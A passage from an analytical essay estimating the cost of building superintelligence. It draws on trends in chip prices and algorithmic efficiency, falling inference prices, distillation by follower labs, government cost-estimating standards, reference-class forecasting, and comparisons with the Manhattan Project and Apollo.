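The average over a longer period is much the same. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much, after inflation, as its P100 did in 2016, and is roughly 200 times as fast. A dollar therefore buys about 37 times as much performance, which works out to growth of about 1.5-fold a year over nine years. These figures use the chips' rated speeds, which don't account for memory or the connections between chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that capacity for running AI agents, on an index that includes memory and connections,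 grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity alone grew 2.6-fold.

Better methods have cut the compute needed for training much faster than better chips have cut the price of compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models on a single scale of capability, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. To separate the effect of better methods from that of bigger training runs, it uses three families of Meta's Llama models. Meta trained the large and small models within each family in the same way, so any difference in their capability should come from compute alone.

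Extra compute explained only part of the progress among leading models. The rest came to about 0.3 points a year on the scale, the same gain as from a sixfold increase in training compute. So each year, reaching a given capability takes about a sixth as many FLOP as the year before.

The sixfold figure is an average of estimates that range from 1-fold, meaning no progress, to 50-fold. The estimate is fourfold for the Llama 2 family and twentyfold for the Llama 3.1 family. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models and assumed that methods improve at the same rate for small and large training runs, an assumption they lacked the data to test.

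In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho reviews published estimates of how fast AI methods are becoming more efficient, which range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. His best guess, which includes gains from better training data, is tenfold, and he thinks the true rate is probably between twofold and 50-fold. He finds even the tenfold figure a little suspicious because GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. At that rate, V3's methods should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, but the two designs don't look that different.

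The largest falls are in the price of running finished models. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest price at each date of running a model that reached a set score on benchmarks. They used five benchmarks, covering mathematics, the hard sciences and games of skill such as chess. The price fell 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. On mathematics it fell 16- to 19-fold a year, and on game puzzles 7- to 10-fold.

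Their main example is GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science. In January 2025 OpenAI released a model that scored 75% on it for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for four hundredths of a cent a question, about 725 times less.

The price of a capability falls more slowly as the capability ages. Soon after a model first reaches a score, the price of reaching that score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year, but two years later the rate is 4.7-fold. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a score can charge a premium for a short time, until rivals catch up. If so, some of the early fall is only a shrinking profit margin.

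They regard their numbers as reasonably representative but not exact. One reader, Nils Lehr, pointed out under the article that AI companies lose money, so part of the fall in prices may come from investors subsidising customers. Another, Mira, argued that the price of finished work includes retries, checks and a person to sign it off, and would fall much more slowly than the price of reaching a given test score.

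Mira's point has some support. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee. So a falling price for a benchmark score is weak evidence about the price of a system that outperforms the best humans at nearly everything.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026), a study from MIT, found a slower fall. The researchers collected price lists from the Internet Archive for April 2024 to November 2025 and calculated what each model would have cost to run on three benchmarks. They concentrated on models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. The price of the same performance fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold on a set of mathematics problems. On software tasks it fell 4.7-fold, but they had only 13 data points, and the 90%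 interval of 0.7 to 32 includes the possibility that the price did not fall.

An earlier analysis by Epoch AI estimated that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, and 40-fold a year for matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions. Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons for their lower result. They measured the price of running a whole benchmark instead of the price per token, and newer reasoning models use many more tokens for each answer. They also included far more models, and their data begin after the first rush of price cuts. Their estimate and the 13-fold one cover different benchmarks and months, so they don't necessarily conflict.

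Gundlach and colleagues also estimated how much of the fall in prices came from better methods. They looked at *open-weight* models, which anyone can run because the developer has published the model's internal numbers. Competition therefore keeps the price of these models close to the cost of the chips. They got about 4.6 times cheaper each year on both the science and the mathematics questions. After dividing out the fall in chip prices, better methods account for a little over a threefold fall each year.

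| Yearly fall in price | Science questions | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |
| Part due to cheaper chips | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Part due to better methods | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |
| Part due to competition between sellers | 1.2-fold | 2.5-fold |

The three parts multiply to give the total. On mathematics, where prices fell fastest, competition lowered them almost as much as better methods did. Competition can't keep doing this for long, because sellers eventually run out of margin to cut.

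Meanwhile, the price of using the best available model has gone up. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the top-scoring model on their benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year. In their hypothetical example, computing gets 10 times cheaper but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much of it, so the best result costs 10 times more. In 2024, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run one of its reasoning models on a set of abstract puzzles.

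Training at the frontier has also become more expensive. The cost of the most expensive run has roughly doubled each year since GPT-4, and Anthropic's total compute bill has grown about fourfold a year. So there is published evidence both that AI is getting 13 times cheaper every year and that it is getting several times more expensive. Superintelligence would be a new best result, so its first builder would pay frontier prices.

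### From a trillion dollars to a laptop

In Yampolskiy's illustration, taken literally, the price falls by a factor of 500 million, from $1 trillion to the $2,000 price of a laptop. The number of years this takes is the logarithm of 500 million divided by the logarithm of the factor by which the price falls each year. The table also gives the years to reach $1 billion, which many companies could pay, and $10 million, which thousands of organisations could.

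| Yearly fall | What falls at about this rate | Years to $1 billion | Years to $10 million | Years to $2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13-fold | The price of running a model at a fixed score | 2.7 | 4.5 | 7.8 |
| 10-fold | Yampolskiy's example | 3 | 5 | 8.7 |
| 6-fold | Training compute for a set capability | 3.9 | 6.4 | 11 |
| 3-fold | The slower estimate for better methods | 6.3 | 10 | 18 |
| 1.4-fold | The price of chip performance | 21 | 34 | 60 |

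The top row doesn't apply to building a model, because it gives the price of running one, which excludes the cost of training. For training, the rates of improvement in methods and chips multiply. If methods improve sixfold a year and chips 1.5-fold, the combined rate is ninefold, and a laptop would be enough after about nine years. If the rates are threefold and 1.4-fold, the combined rate is 4.2-fold, and it would take 14 years. Yampolskiy's tenfold is therefore only slightly faster than the middle estimates for training costs, whether or not he had them in mind.

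The one good direct record of how the cost of training a particular model has changed is for GPT-2, which OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train in 2019. In January 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, reported matching it in three hours on eight H100 chips for about $73 (quoted in Willison 2026). That is a 600-fold reduction in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a cost of $1 trillion would take 22 years to fall to $2,000.

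GPT-2 was a weak model, and the cost of weak capabilities seems to fall more slowly than that of strong ones. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching the highest range of science scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest range fell only 1.7-fold. Together with the slowdown that Roodman and Bye found, this suggests that it is wrong to assume a steady yearly rate for a 500-million-fold fall.

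Suppose the cost of ASI fell 75-fold a year at first, and that rate slowed evenly to 4.7-fold over two years. After those two years, the cost would be about 350 times lower, or just under $3 billion. If it kept falling 4.7-fold a year, ASI would cost as little as a laptop about 11 years after the start. If methods stopped improving and only chips got better, that would take nearly 40 years.

Another way to check the claim is to work out how much computation $2,000 buys. At $2 an hour, it rents an H800 for 1,000 hours, which yields about 9 × 10²⁰ useful FLOP at a utilisation of 0.25. A laptop running at 10 trillion useful FLOP a second would need almost three years to do as much. Cotra estimates that a human brain performs 10²⁴ FLOP by age 32, about 1,100 times more. On that estimate, a superintelligence trained for $2,000 today would have to learn from about a thousandth of the computation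 that a person needs and still surpass the best people.

That is possible, because evolution did not select for using few FLOP and Cotra's figure could be far too high or too low. Cheaper chips alone would also close a 1,100-fold gap in about 18 years if the computation a dollar buys kept growing 49% a year. But if a developer had only matched the brain's efficiency by then, the result would be a machine that learns like a person and has one lifetime of experience.

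Another difficulty is that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with the size of the training run. Ho describes experiments in which the modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM in a run of 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times larger. Extrapolating this trend to 10²³ FLOP gives an efficiency gain of more than 20,000 times, nearly all of it from the transformer and Chinchilla scaling.

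If most progress is of this kind, it came partly from the growth of training runs, and Forethought notes that it would have looked much smaller otherwise. A developer training on a laptop would be using runs so small that these methods bring little advantage. The evidence is thin, because the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP and everything above that is extrapolation. Ho also thinks that better data is a more convincing explanation of recent progress, and carefully chosen data might help a small run as much as a large one.

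### The fall begins after someone has paid

All these rates describe capabilities that some model already had. Aaron Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, distinguishes *catch-up* progress from progress at the frontier. Researchers measure catch-up progress by comparing the compute used by the first model to reach some level with the smaller amounts that later models needed. Progress at the frontier is how much further the best models get because methods have improved, and it is much harder to measure.

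Measuring it properly would mean knowing, for example, how much compute training a model like GPT-4 would have taken with 2012 methods. Nobody knows, because nobody has trained one that way. Researchers usually train small models with the old methods and extrapolate, which can give badly wrong estimates if the old methods behave differently at scale.

Scher measured catch-up for models released from 2023 to 2025 by tracking the smallest training run that had reached each capability level by each date. The median fall in its size across the levels was 16-fold a year, and the weighted average was nearly 60-fold. For the following year he expected a fall of about 20-fold, with an 80% chance that it would be between 2-fold and 200-fold. The yearly falls for individual levels ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold, usually because only a few models had reached a level and two of them were released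 close together.

Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and one of Ho's co-authors, objected in the discussion that two runs that used compute extravagantly, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had driven the result, because later models could easily match them with less. Scher removed both and got an average of 44-fold and the same median of 16-fold. Shah accepted that he had been wrong about their influence.

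Shah still thought the method overstated progress, because developers tune later models more closely to the benchmarks. But he agreed that threefold was too low. He forecast that the smallest training run able to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp would shrink about 13-fold in a year.

A tenfold or twentyfold rate of catch-up is therefore quite believable, but the data only cover capabilities that some model has already reached. Anyone who applies the rate to superintelligence before it exists is assuming that methods improve as fast on unsolved problems as on solved ones.

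If that assumption is right, it has odd consequences. Suppose ASI would cost $1 trillion to train with today's methods and chips, and that this cost falls ninefold a year. Suppose also that the most anyone will pay for a training run is $500 million now and doubles each year. Someone could then afford to train ASI after about 2.6 years, for roughly $3 billion.

Nobody would pay the trillion dollars, because waiting is so much cheaper. If the starting price were a thousand times higher, the falling price would meet growing budgets after five years, at about $16 billion. If the price started at a trillion dollars but fell only fourfold a year, they would meet at around $6 billion. Under steady progress, the price the first builder pays depends mostly on how large budgets have become by the time superintelligence is affordable, and much less on the starting price.

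These prices cover only the final training run, and companies have been spending several times as much on research as well. That research also helps bring prices down. If every laboratory waited for ASI to become cheap, nobody would do the research, and prices would fall only as chips improved.

### What followers save

Denain and Wu describe several ways a company that comes second can avoid much of the expense. Ideas spread through publications and rumours, and rivals can study a leading model's behaviour to work out how its developer made it. Knowing that something is possible also lets a follower concentrate its efforts.

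Distillation, or training on the outputs of a stronger model, probably saves the most. An early example was DistilBERT, a compressed version of Google's language model BERT. According to Epoch AI, it kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters, and training it took 3% of the compute used to train BERT.

Anthropic disclosed that MiniMax had collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models, more than DeepSeek or Moonshot had. If each exchange averaged 2,000 tokens and MiniMax paid $15 per million tokens, the whole collection would have cost about $390,000, less than 0.3% of what MiniMax spent on research compute in a year.

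A follower that skips experiments should spend a larger share of its research compute on final runs. MiniMax did, but Z.ai did not. The testing company Andon Labs found that Z.ai's GLM-5 model often identifies itself as Claude, which hints that Z.ai distilled anyway. Denain and Wu give this little weight, because a model can pick up the habit from AI-written text on the web. If Z.ai did distil, its low share of spending on final runs would be harder to explain, unless distilling companies use their savings to run more of their own experiments.

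DeepSeek-V3 is the usual example of a model that caught up with earlier ones cheaply, but the first builder of superintelligence would have no existing superintelligence to copy. Ho points out that distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, lowers the compute needed to match an existing model but doesn't let a developer surpass the best model it can learn from. DistilBERT, for example, was distilled from BERT, so a full account of its cost would include the cost of BERT.

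Rivals trying to copy an ASI might have a harder time than MiniMax did. The ASI's owner could keep it for internal use or sell only its finished work, leaving rivals few outputs to train on. They would still know that someone had succeeded, which would help them raise money and decide which methods to drop.

Cheaper computing also helps the leaders. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) separates an *access effect*, which lets more people reach a given level of performance, from a *performance effect*, which lets everyone reach higher performance on the same budget. In its model, a large investor reaches a capability first, and by the time efficiency has improved enough for a smaller investor to reach it, the large investor has more advanced capabilities.

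Suppose one laboratory spends $10 billion on training each year, another spends $100 million, and training becomes ten times more efficient every year. The smaller laboratory matches the larger one's results two years later. By then the larger laboratory's training is also 100 times more efficient, so it is still two years ahead. That lead is short, but it might matter a great deal if the larger laboratory has built superintelligence, because the first ASI could spend those two years improving itself.

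### The case for cheap superintelligence in the end

Yampolskiy's conclusion could still be right. Studies using different methods all find that every level of AI performance they have tracked for long has become far cheaper to reach. Their estimates of the yearly fall range from threefold to twentyfold, but over a few decades that difference would affect only how soon ASI became cheap to build. If the first ASI costs $100 billion and the cost then falls 2.5-fold a year, as GPT-2's did, another developer could build one for about $10 million after ten years.

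The danger that worries Yampolskiy would arise well before superintelligence could be built on a laptop, because thousands of companies, universities and criminal groups could raise $10 million. Starting from his figure of $1 trillion, the cost would fall to $10 million in ten years even at the slower estimated rate of improvement in methods, without any gains from better chips.

The first ASI might also make later ones cheaper to build, since its owner could set many copies to look for cheaper ways to build similar systems. If the search went well, the cost would fall faster than any trend in the data.

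The weakest part of the case is how far it extrapolates. Roodman and Bye have about three years of detailed prices, and Gundlach and colleagues have less than two. The laptop requires a fall about 700,000 times as large as the one in the GPQA example, which is already among the most dramatic reported. At recent rates, improvements in chips alone would take at least half a century to produce that fall, so reaching it sooner would require methods that nobody has found.

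Laboratories also found better methods while their compute budgets were multiplying, so a slump in funding could slow both the fall in prices and the growth of frontier systems. Anyone waiting for superintelligence to become cheap would therefore depend on others continuing to fund frontier development.

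## How can a cost figure without sources be judged?

Yampolskiy's trillion dollars and Son's five trillion a year were both given without an explanation. Officials who approve warships and railways often face unexplained figures too, and cost estimators have developed several ways to test them.

### The auditors' four tests

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for the US Congress, published its rules for cost estimates in 2009 and updated them in its *Cost Estimating and Assessment Guide* (2020). According to GAO's *The Four Characteristics of a Reliable Cost Estimate*, a reliable estimate must be comprehensive, well documented, accurate and credible.

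A comprehensive estimate defines the whole programme and includes every cost exactly once. If an estimate is well documented, an outsider can repeat the calculation and trace every number to its source. An accurate estimate uses the records of comparable programmes, allows for inflation and contains few arithmetic mistakes, and the estimators update it when the programme changes. To make an estimate credible, the estimators state its limits, test how much the total changes when the main assumptions change, and say how confident they are. They also check the most expensive items by a second method and compare the total with an independent group's estimate.

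GAO treats an estimate as reliable if it "substantially or fully" meets these standards (Leotta 2019, *GAO Updated New and Coming Best Practice Guides*). Professional estimates often fall short. The US Navy budgeted $11.4 billion for the aircraft carrier CVN-79, and GAO's *Assessing the Reliability of a Cost Estimate* found that sum likely to be too small. The estimate fell short of the standards even though the Navy could compare CVN-79 with a very similar ship, the previous carrier CVN-78. It was substantially comprehensive but only partially well documented. The Navy had not described its method or backed up the savings it expected compared with CVN-78.

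Three of the unsourced claims about superintelligence do worse.

| Claim | Comprehensive? | Well documented? | Accurate? | Credible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Son: almost $5 trillion a year by 2040 | Partially. It covers data centres, chips and energy, with no breakdown | No. He did not explain it | Doubtful. It allows about $8 billion per new gigawatt if equipment lasts five years | No. He gave no range, and SoftBank has a large stake in OpenAI |
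| Safe Superintelligence: the $7 billion to $8 billion it has raised | No. The money may pay only for the next stage | No. The company has published no estimate | Nobody can tell, because no one has finished a similar project | No. Outsiders inferred the figure from its fundraising |
| Yampolskiy: one day, a laptop | No. It omits the research that lowers the price | No. The trillion-dollar starting price has no source | Partially. A tenfold yearly fall is near the middle estimates for training | No. Plausible rates of decline move the date by decades |

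Some large figures are much better supported. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that American AI data centres will require about $10.3 trillion of investment from 2025 to 2032. He starts from a 200-megawatt campus that costs about $8.2 billion, or $41 billion per gigawatt, and expects companies to finish 183 gigawatts by 2032 and another 118 gigawatts later.

Anyone can check how those numbers fit together. The 183 gigawatts cost $7.5 trillion, which leaves $2.8 trillion for the later projects. That is a little over half of their full cost, a reasonable share for projects still under construction. A reader who thinks $41 billion per gigawatt is too high can substitute another rate. Columbia Business School's *Financial Risk Hiding Inside AI Boom* reported an earlier version of the estimate, which put the investment at roughly 2.8% of US output a year. The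 newer version puts it at 3.6%, which is the sort of revision GAO expects. The estimate covers data centres and does not predict whether any of them will produce superintelligence.

A claim that fails all four tests can still turn out to be right, and Son's might. But he has given no reason to prefer $5 trillion to $2 trillion or $20 trillion.

### How much of the project has anyone designed?

AACE International, an association of cost engineers, sorts estimates into five classes based only on how fully the project is defined. The estimator's reputation and the number of digits in the total don't affect the class.

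Western Power, an Australian electricity company, lists the accuracy it expects from each class of estimate. The ranges are for 80% confidence, so even when an estimate is properly prepared, the actual cost should fall outside the range one time in five.

| Class | Share of the project defined | Typical use | Widest expected range around the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% to 2% | Screening a concept | 50% below to 100% above |
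| 4 | 1% to 15% | Comparing options | 30% below to 50% above |
| 3 | 10% to 40% | Authorising a budget | 20% below to 30% above |
| 2 | 30% to 75% | Controlling costs or bidding | 15% below to 20% above |
| 1 | 65% to 100% | Checking a bid | 10% below to 15% above |

The top of a Class 5 range is four times the bottom. Superintelligence does not really qualify even for this class, because no one knows exactly what it would be or whether it would work, whereas an engineer screening a substation concept knows both about a substation. Cotra's estimates of the compute needed for transformative AI also span far more than a factor of four.

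Parts of a forecast can still deserve a good grade. A company's cost estimate for a data centre it has designed and put out to tender might be accurate to within 20%, but the number of data centres needed for superintelligence is a guess. Multiplying the two gives a total no more reliable than the guess, which careful pricing of chips and buildings can hide. ASTM International's *Standard Classification for Cost Estimate Classification System* (2024) warns that people who use estimates often misinterpret their quality.

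### Looking at similar projects

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued that planners go wrong by taking an "inside view", in which they think through the steps of their own project and ignore how similar projects turned out.

Kahneman and several colleagues expected to write a textbook in about two years. He asked one colleague, who had experience of such books, how long other groups had taken. The colleague could not remember any that took less than seven years, and said about 40% had never finished. The group carried on anyway and finished eight years later. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2024), in *Uniqueness Bias*, retell the story as a warning to people who plan large projects.

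Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects at Oxford and the IT University of Copenhagen, turned the outside view into a procedure called *reference-class forecasting*. The estimator picks a group of similar finished projects, works out how far their costs exceeded the original estimates, and raises the new estimate to match.

*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) describes the first practical use of reference class forecasting, on transport projects. A road builder willing to accept a 50% risk of going over budget should add 15% to the estimate, and a railway builder should add 40%. *Reference class forecasting*, a 2025 review by Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, gives 68% as the amount a railway builder would have to add to cut the risk to 10%. Britain was the first European country to require the method for government-backed transport projects.

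*Why do large projects go over budget?* in strategy+business reports that Flyvbjerg's data, from his book with Dan Gardner, suggest that 91.5% of projects go over budget, over schedule or both, with a mean cost overrun of 62%. The average overrun varies greatly by type of project.

| Reference class | Cost overrun | What a $1 billion estimate becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rail, average | 40% | $1.4 billion |
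| IT, average | 73% | $1.7 billion |
| Dams, average | 96% | $2.0 billion |
| Olympic Games, average | 157% | $2.6 billion |
| The worst of 25 project types, average | 238% | $3.4 billion |
| The James Webb Space Telescope | 450% | $5.5 billion |

Building superintelligence resembles an IT project in some ways, and IT projects are the hardest class to use for comparison. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (2022) found that the worst overruns follow a distribution with so many extreme cases that it has no mean. A few new disasters could therefore move even a large sample's average a long way, so the 73% in the table is a poor guide to the next project. *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* compared different types of project and found this problem only in IT.

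Flyvbjerg and his colleagues have heard many projects described as unlike any earlier one, as superintelligence could be. They asked the managers of 219 IT projects to rate how unique theirs was, from one to ten. Each extra point went with about five percentage points more cost overrun, so a "truly one of a kind" project overran by about 45 percentage points more than an ordinary one. They suggest that managers who think their project is unique don't learn from others, and that some exaggerate its novelty to attract funding. But the managers gave their ratings after the projects had finished, so some may have called a project unique to excuse its cost.

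Reference-class forecasting has critics. Cantarelli and colleagues cite researchers who blame overruns on complexity and honest error more than on bias, and who point out that estimators are sometimes too pessimistic. A study of one very large Danish public project found that the method did not improve the project's estimates. A sponsor can also defeat the method by submitting a lower figure, knowing that someone will raise it.

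The procedure corrects an existing estimate, so it is of little use when a claim about the cost of superintelligence has no source. For example, adding 73% to the $8 billion that Safe Superintelligence has raised gives $13.8 billion, which is no better founded as a cost estimate than the $8 billion.

The overrun data also come from finished projects, while the main risk for a superintelligence project is that it never succeeds. If each attempt costs $10 billion and one in five works, investors as a group pay $50 billion for each success, even if every attempt stays within its budget.

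Fusion researchers face a similar difficulty, since nobody has built a fusion power plant. Cantarelli and colleagues cite a proposal to compare such plants with other projects of similar novelty and complexity. For superintelligence, people usually make the comparison with the Manhattan Project and Apollo.

### The bomb and the Moon

The Manhattan Project cost $2.2 billion from 1942 to 1946, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. That is about $36 billion in today's money, according to TechRadar's *The AI boom is now consuming more money than Apollo* (2026). The first estimate was about $148 million for 1942 to 1944. The final cost was about 15 times the estimate, a far larger overrun than any in the table above, though the project also ran longer than the estimate assumed.

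Historians know what the government spent on Apollo in great detail, and its price in today's money still depends on the method.

| What someone counts | Cost |
|---|---|
| Dollars spent at the time, 1960 to 1973 | $25.8 billion |
| The same, adjusted for consumer prices to 2025 | $189 billion |
| The same, adjusted with NASA's own price index to 2025 | $309 billion |
| The same share of the US economy, in 2019 | $641 billion |

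The first and third figures come from The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?*, the second from BGR's *How Much Did NASA's Apollo Program Actually Cost The US?* and the last from Dreier's *A new accounting for Apollo*. A writer can make AI spending look enormous by comparing it with $189 billion, or modest by comparing it with $641 billion.

The comparison with superintelligence has some merit, because both programmes built things that nobody had built before. The Manhattan Project paid for two fuels, uranium and plutonium, because its leaders didn't know which would work. A company with several ideas about superintelligence may also have to pay for more than one. The Moon programmes also suggest that a second success costs less than the first. America spent about $290 billion up to the first Apollo landing, while the current Artemis programme should have spent about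 $105 billion by its first landing in 2028, according to The Planetary Society's *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*.

The case against the comparison is stronger. By 1942 physicists understood fission well enough to estimate roughly how much uranium or plutonium a bomb needed, whereas AI researchers have no such estimate of the compute needed for superintelligence. Both programmes also had a single clear goal, and everyone could see when they had reached it.

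The Congressional Research Service adds that the government was the only customer, so neither product had to sell. In February 1944 congressional leaders gave the Manhattan Project effectively unlimited funding while knowing almost nothing about it. AI companies, by contrast, have to keep investors and customers paying. The historian Adam Tooze (2026) draws the same contrast in financial terms in *Against historic normalization*, repeating a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have caused a huge stock market crash.

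Both of these programmes were also successes. The Congressional Research Service compared them with federal research on energy technology after the oil shocks of the 1970s, which cost $118 billion over 35 years, while Apollo cost $98 billion (both in 2008 dollars). Most observers consider the energy research less successful, so a fair reference class would include it, along with other expensive research programmes that found little.

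The Manhattan Project and Apollo are better evidence of what a country will pay. Each took about 0.4% of US output in its most expensive year, a share now equal to about $122 billion a year. Alphabet alone planned to spend up to $205 billion in 2026. Epoch AI's calculation uses 0.8%, which covers all of NASA.

For data-centre spending, earlier building booms are a better comparison. Van Nieuwerburgh's figure of 3.6% of output a year compares with 2.2% for the railways in the late 1800s and a little over 1% each for the interstate highways and the telecoms expansion of the 1990s, according to CNA's *Financing of historic AI buildout raises systemic risks in US, researcher says*. The railway and telecoms booms both ended in busts, even though railway investors already knew that trains worked.

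### Why a low price is hard to disprove

If someone says that superintelligence needs at least $1 trillion, a company that builds it for $10 billion proves them wrong. But if someone says that a route exists for $50 million, they can answer every failure, even one that cost $10 billion, by saying that the company took the wrong route.

Building a model at some price shows only that the minimum cost is no higher than that price. DeepSeek-V3's final training run cost about $5.6 million in rented computing, so given what DeepSeek already knew, the minimum for a model of that quality in 2024 was at most about $5.6 million, and it could have been $1 million.

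The minimum cost of training a model can be far below what anyone has achieved, as GPT-2 shows. Chips improved roughly 16-fold between OpenAI's $43,000 training run in 2019 and Karpathy's $73 copy in 2026. Karpathy's methods would therefore have cost about $1,200 on 2019 hardware, assuming they would have run on it. A person who claimed in 2019 that someone could train GPT-2 for $1,200 would probably have been right, even though every laboratory would have failed to do it and the person might have had no evidence.

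Failed attempts are still some evidence against a cheap route to superintelligence if the teams that failed would have had a good chance of finding one. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that a cheap route exists, and that each serious team would have a 10% chance of finding it if it does. After 20 teams fail, the observer's estimate that the route exists should fall from 10% to a little over 1%. If each team had only a 1% chance of finding it, the estimate should fall only to about 8%. How much the failures matter therefore depends on how hard the route is to find, and a founder who thinks everyone else is looking in the wrong place has little reason to be discouraged by them.

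Outsiders can also examine more of what lies behind a high figure. Trillions of dollars of data centres need chips, power stations and builders, so analysts can compare the plan with what the world's factories produce. Axios did this with Altman's reported $7 trillion, which was more than eight times the yearly budget of the US Department of Defense. A low figure based on a decisive idea may assume only a few researchers and a modest cluster, which gives analysts nothing similar to measure.

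The idea may also have to stay secret, because rivals with more chips would copy it. A company like Safe Superintelligence therefore has a sensible reason to say little, but a company without such an idea would also say little.

### Who gains from a high or low number

Founders raising money have a reason to quote a low price, because few investors will put $1 billion into a project that needs $1 trillion unless they expect others to supply the rest. Cantarelli and colleagues describe a general version of this, *strategic misrepresentation*, in which a project's advocates deliberately distort information to win approval. Sponsors of railways and dams do it by understating costs, because a half-built dam is hard to cancel. People who want to warn the public may also prefer low figures, since a superintelligence that anyone could afford is more frightening.

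High figures also benefit some people. A company with a big budget benefits if investors believe nobody smaller can compete, as Suleyman's figure of hundreds of billions implies. Owners of chip designers and data centres benefit if customers expect to need a lot of chips and data centres. A founder seeking trillions can make a plan for billions look cautious. Axios thought Altman's trillions were best understood as "a flag planted in the discourse" for the idea that no sum is too big to invest in AI.

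Someone's job doesn't always show which way they are biased. Jensen Huang runs Nvidia and profits from spending on AI chips, yet in the week Axios wrote about Altman's $7 trillion plan, Huang pointed out that the cost of compute had fallen a millionfold in a decade. The plan would have increased the supply of chips, which might have hurt Nvidia.

Analysts can also overestimate the cost unintentionally, by underestimating how fast algorithms improve, as Cotra did, or by including data centres that will mostly serve customers.

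These motives are a reason to ask for the calculation behind a figure, but they don't show that the figure is wrong. A speaker with no stake in the answer should also be able to provide a calculation.

### Working backwards from $50 million

A listener can make an unsourced cost figure testable by working out what would have to be true for it to be right. For example, a founder might say, "We can build superintelligence for $50 million," without further explanation.

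At the middle estimate of 4.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, $50 million buys at most about 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, if the founder spends nothing on staff, data or experiments. With plausible rents and utilisation, the figure ranges from about 10²⁵ to 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If half of the run were reinforcement learning, which uses chips less efficiently, the middle estimate would fall to about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the founder is proposing to build a superintelligence with about as much computation as a model from 2023.

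If the $50 million has to cover the whole project, much less is left for the final run. Thirty people at $330,000 a year for two years would cost about $20 million. Existing companies use between 10% and 23% of their research compute on final runs, so $3 million to $7 million of the remaining $30 million would go to the final run. That would buy 1.3 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about as much as DeepSeek-V3 used.

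The next step is to compare the 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP with the compute that superintelligence would need using today's methods. Nobody knows how much it would need, but for each possible amount, the founder's claim implies a particular gain in efficiency.

| FLOP needed with today's methods | Gain the founder must have | Equivalent progress at sixfold a year | Equivalent progress at threefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
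| 10²⁶ | 4.4-fold | 0.8 years | 1.4 years |
| 10²⁸ | 440-fold | 3.4 years | 5.5 years |
| 10³⁰ | 44,000-fold | 6 years | 9.7 years |
| 10³² | 4.4-million-fold | 8.5 years | 14 years |

The gains have to be about 7 to 17 times larger if the $50 million also covers staff and experiments. The first row is close to a minimum, because companies have trained models with around 10²⁶ FLOP and none is a superintelligence. If present methods can't produce a superintelligence at any scale, no gain is large enough, and the founder must have a different kind of system.

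The claim now amounts to roughly "Our methods are 440 times as efficient as everyone else's", which would put a small company three to six years ahead of the whole industry. That is possible, but the founder should be able to demonstrate it for far less than $50 million.

One way to test such a figure is to see whether the founder can match an existing model. DeepSeek-V3's pre-training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP two years ago. If methods have become three times as efficient each year since then, a good laboratory would now need about 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP to match it, or roughly $800,000 of computing. If the founder's methods are another 440 times as efficient, the founder should be able to match V3 for less than $2,000, in about a day on 40 chips.

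An outside group could run the test without learning the secret. It would supply the chips, count the hours and write new exam questions after training ended, so that the model could not have memorised the answers. It would also have to check that the training data contained no outputs from stronger models, because training on them (distillation) would make the method look much better than it was. The founder should also report any failed attempts, because if the tenth run is the first to succeed, the cost includes all ten.

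The founder might fairly reply that the method works only at scale, since this was partly true of the transformer. The founder could then train a series of models, each using ten times as much compute as the last, and compare each with the best ordinary method at the same compute. Suppose the gain was 5-fold at 10¹⁹ FLOP, 15-fold at 10²⁰, 45-fold at 10²¹ and 135-fold at 10²². If the pattern continued, the gain would reach about 400-fold at 10²³, though trends like this can stop. The whole series would cost about $25,000 for the founder's own runs, and several times that with the comparison runs and retries, which a founder with $50 million could easily afford.

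A different kind of system, such as the fast learner Sutskever describes, might do badly on ordinary exams because it starts out knowing little. The right test would measure how quickly it learns. The outside group could invent a game or a programming language, give the system and some human volunteers the same material and the same number of hours to learn it, and compare the results. Today's models learn new things much less readily than people, so a system that kept up with the volunteers would be strong evidence of a new method.

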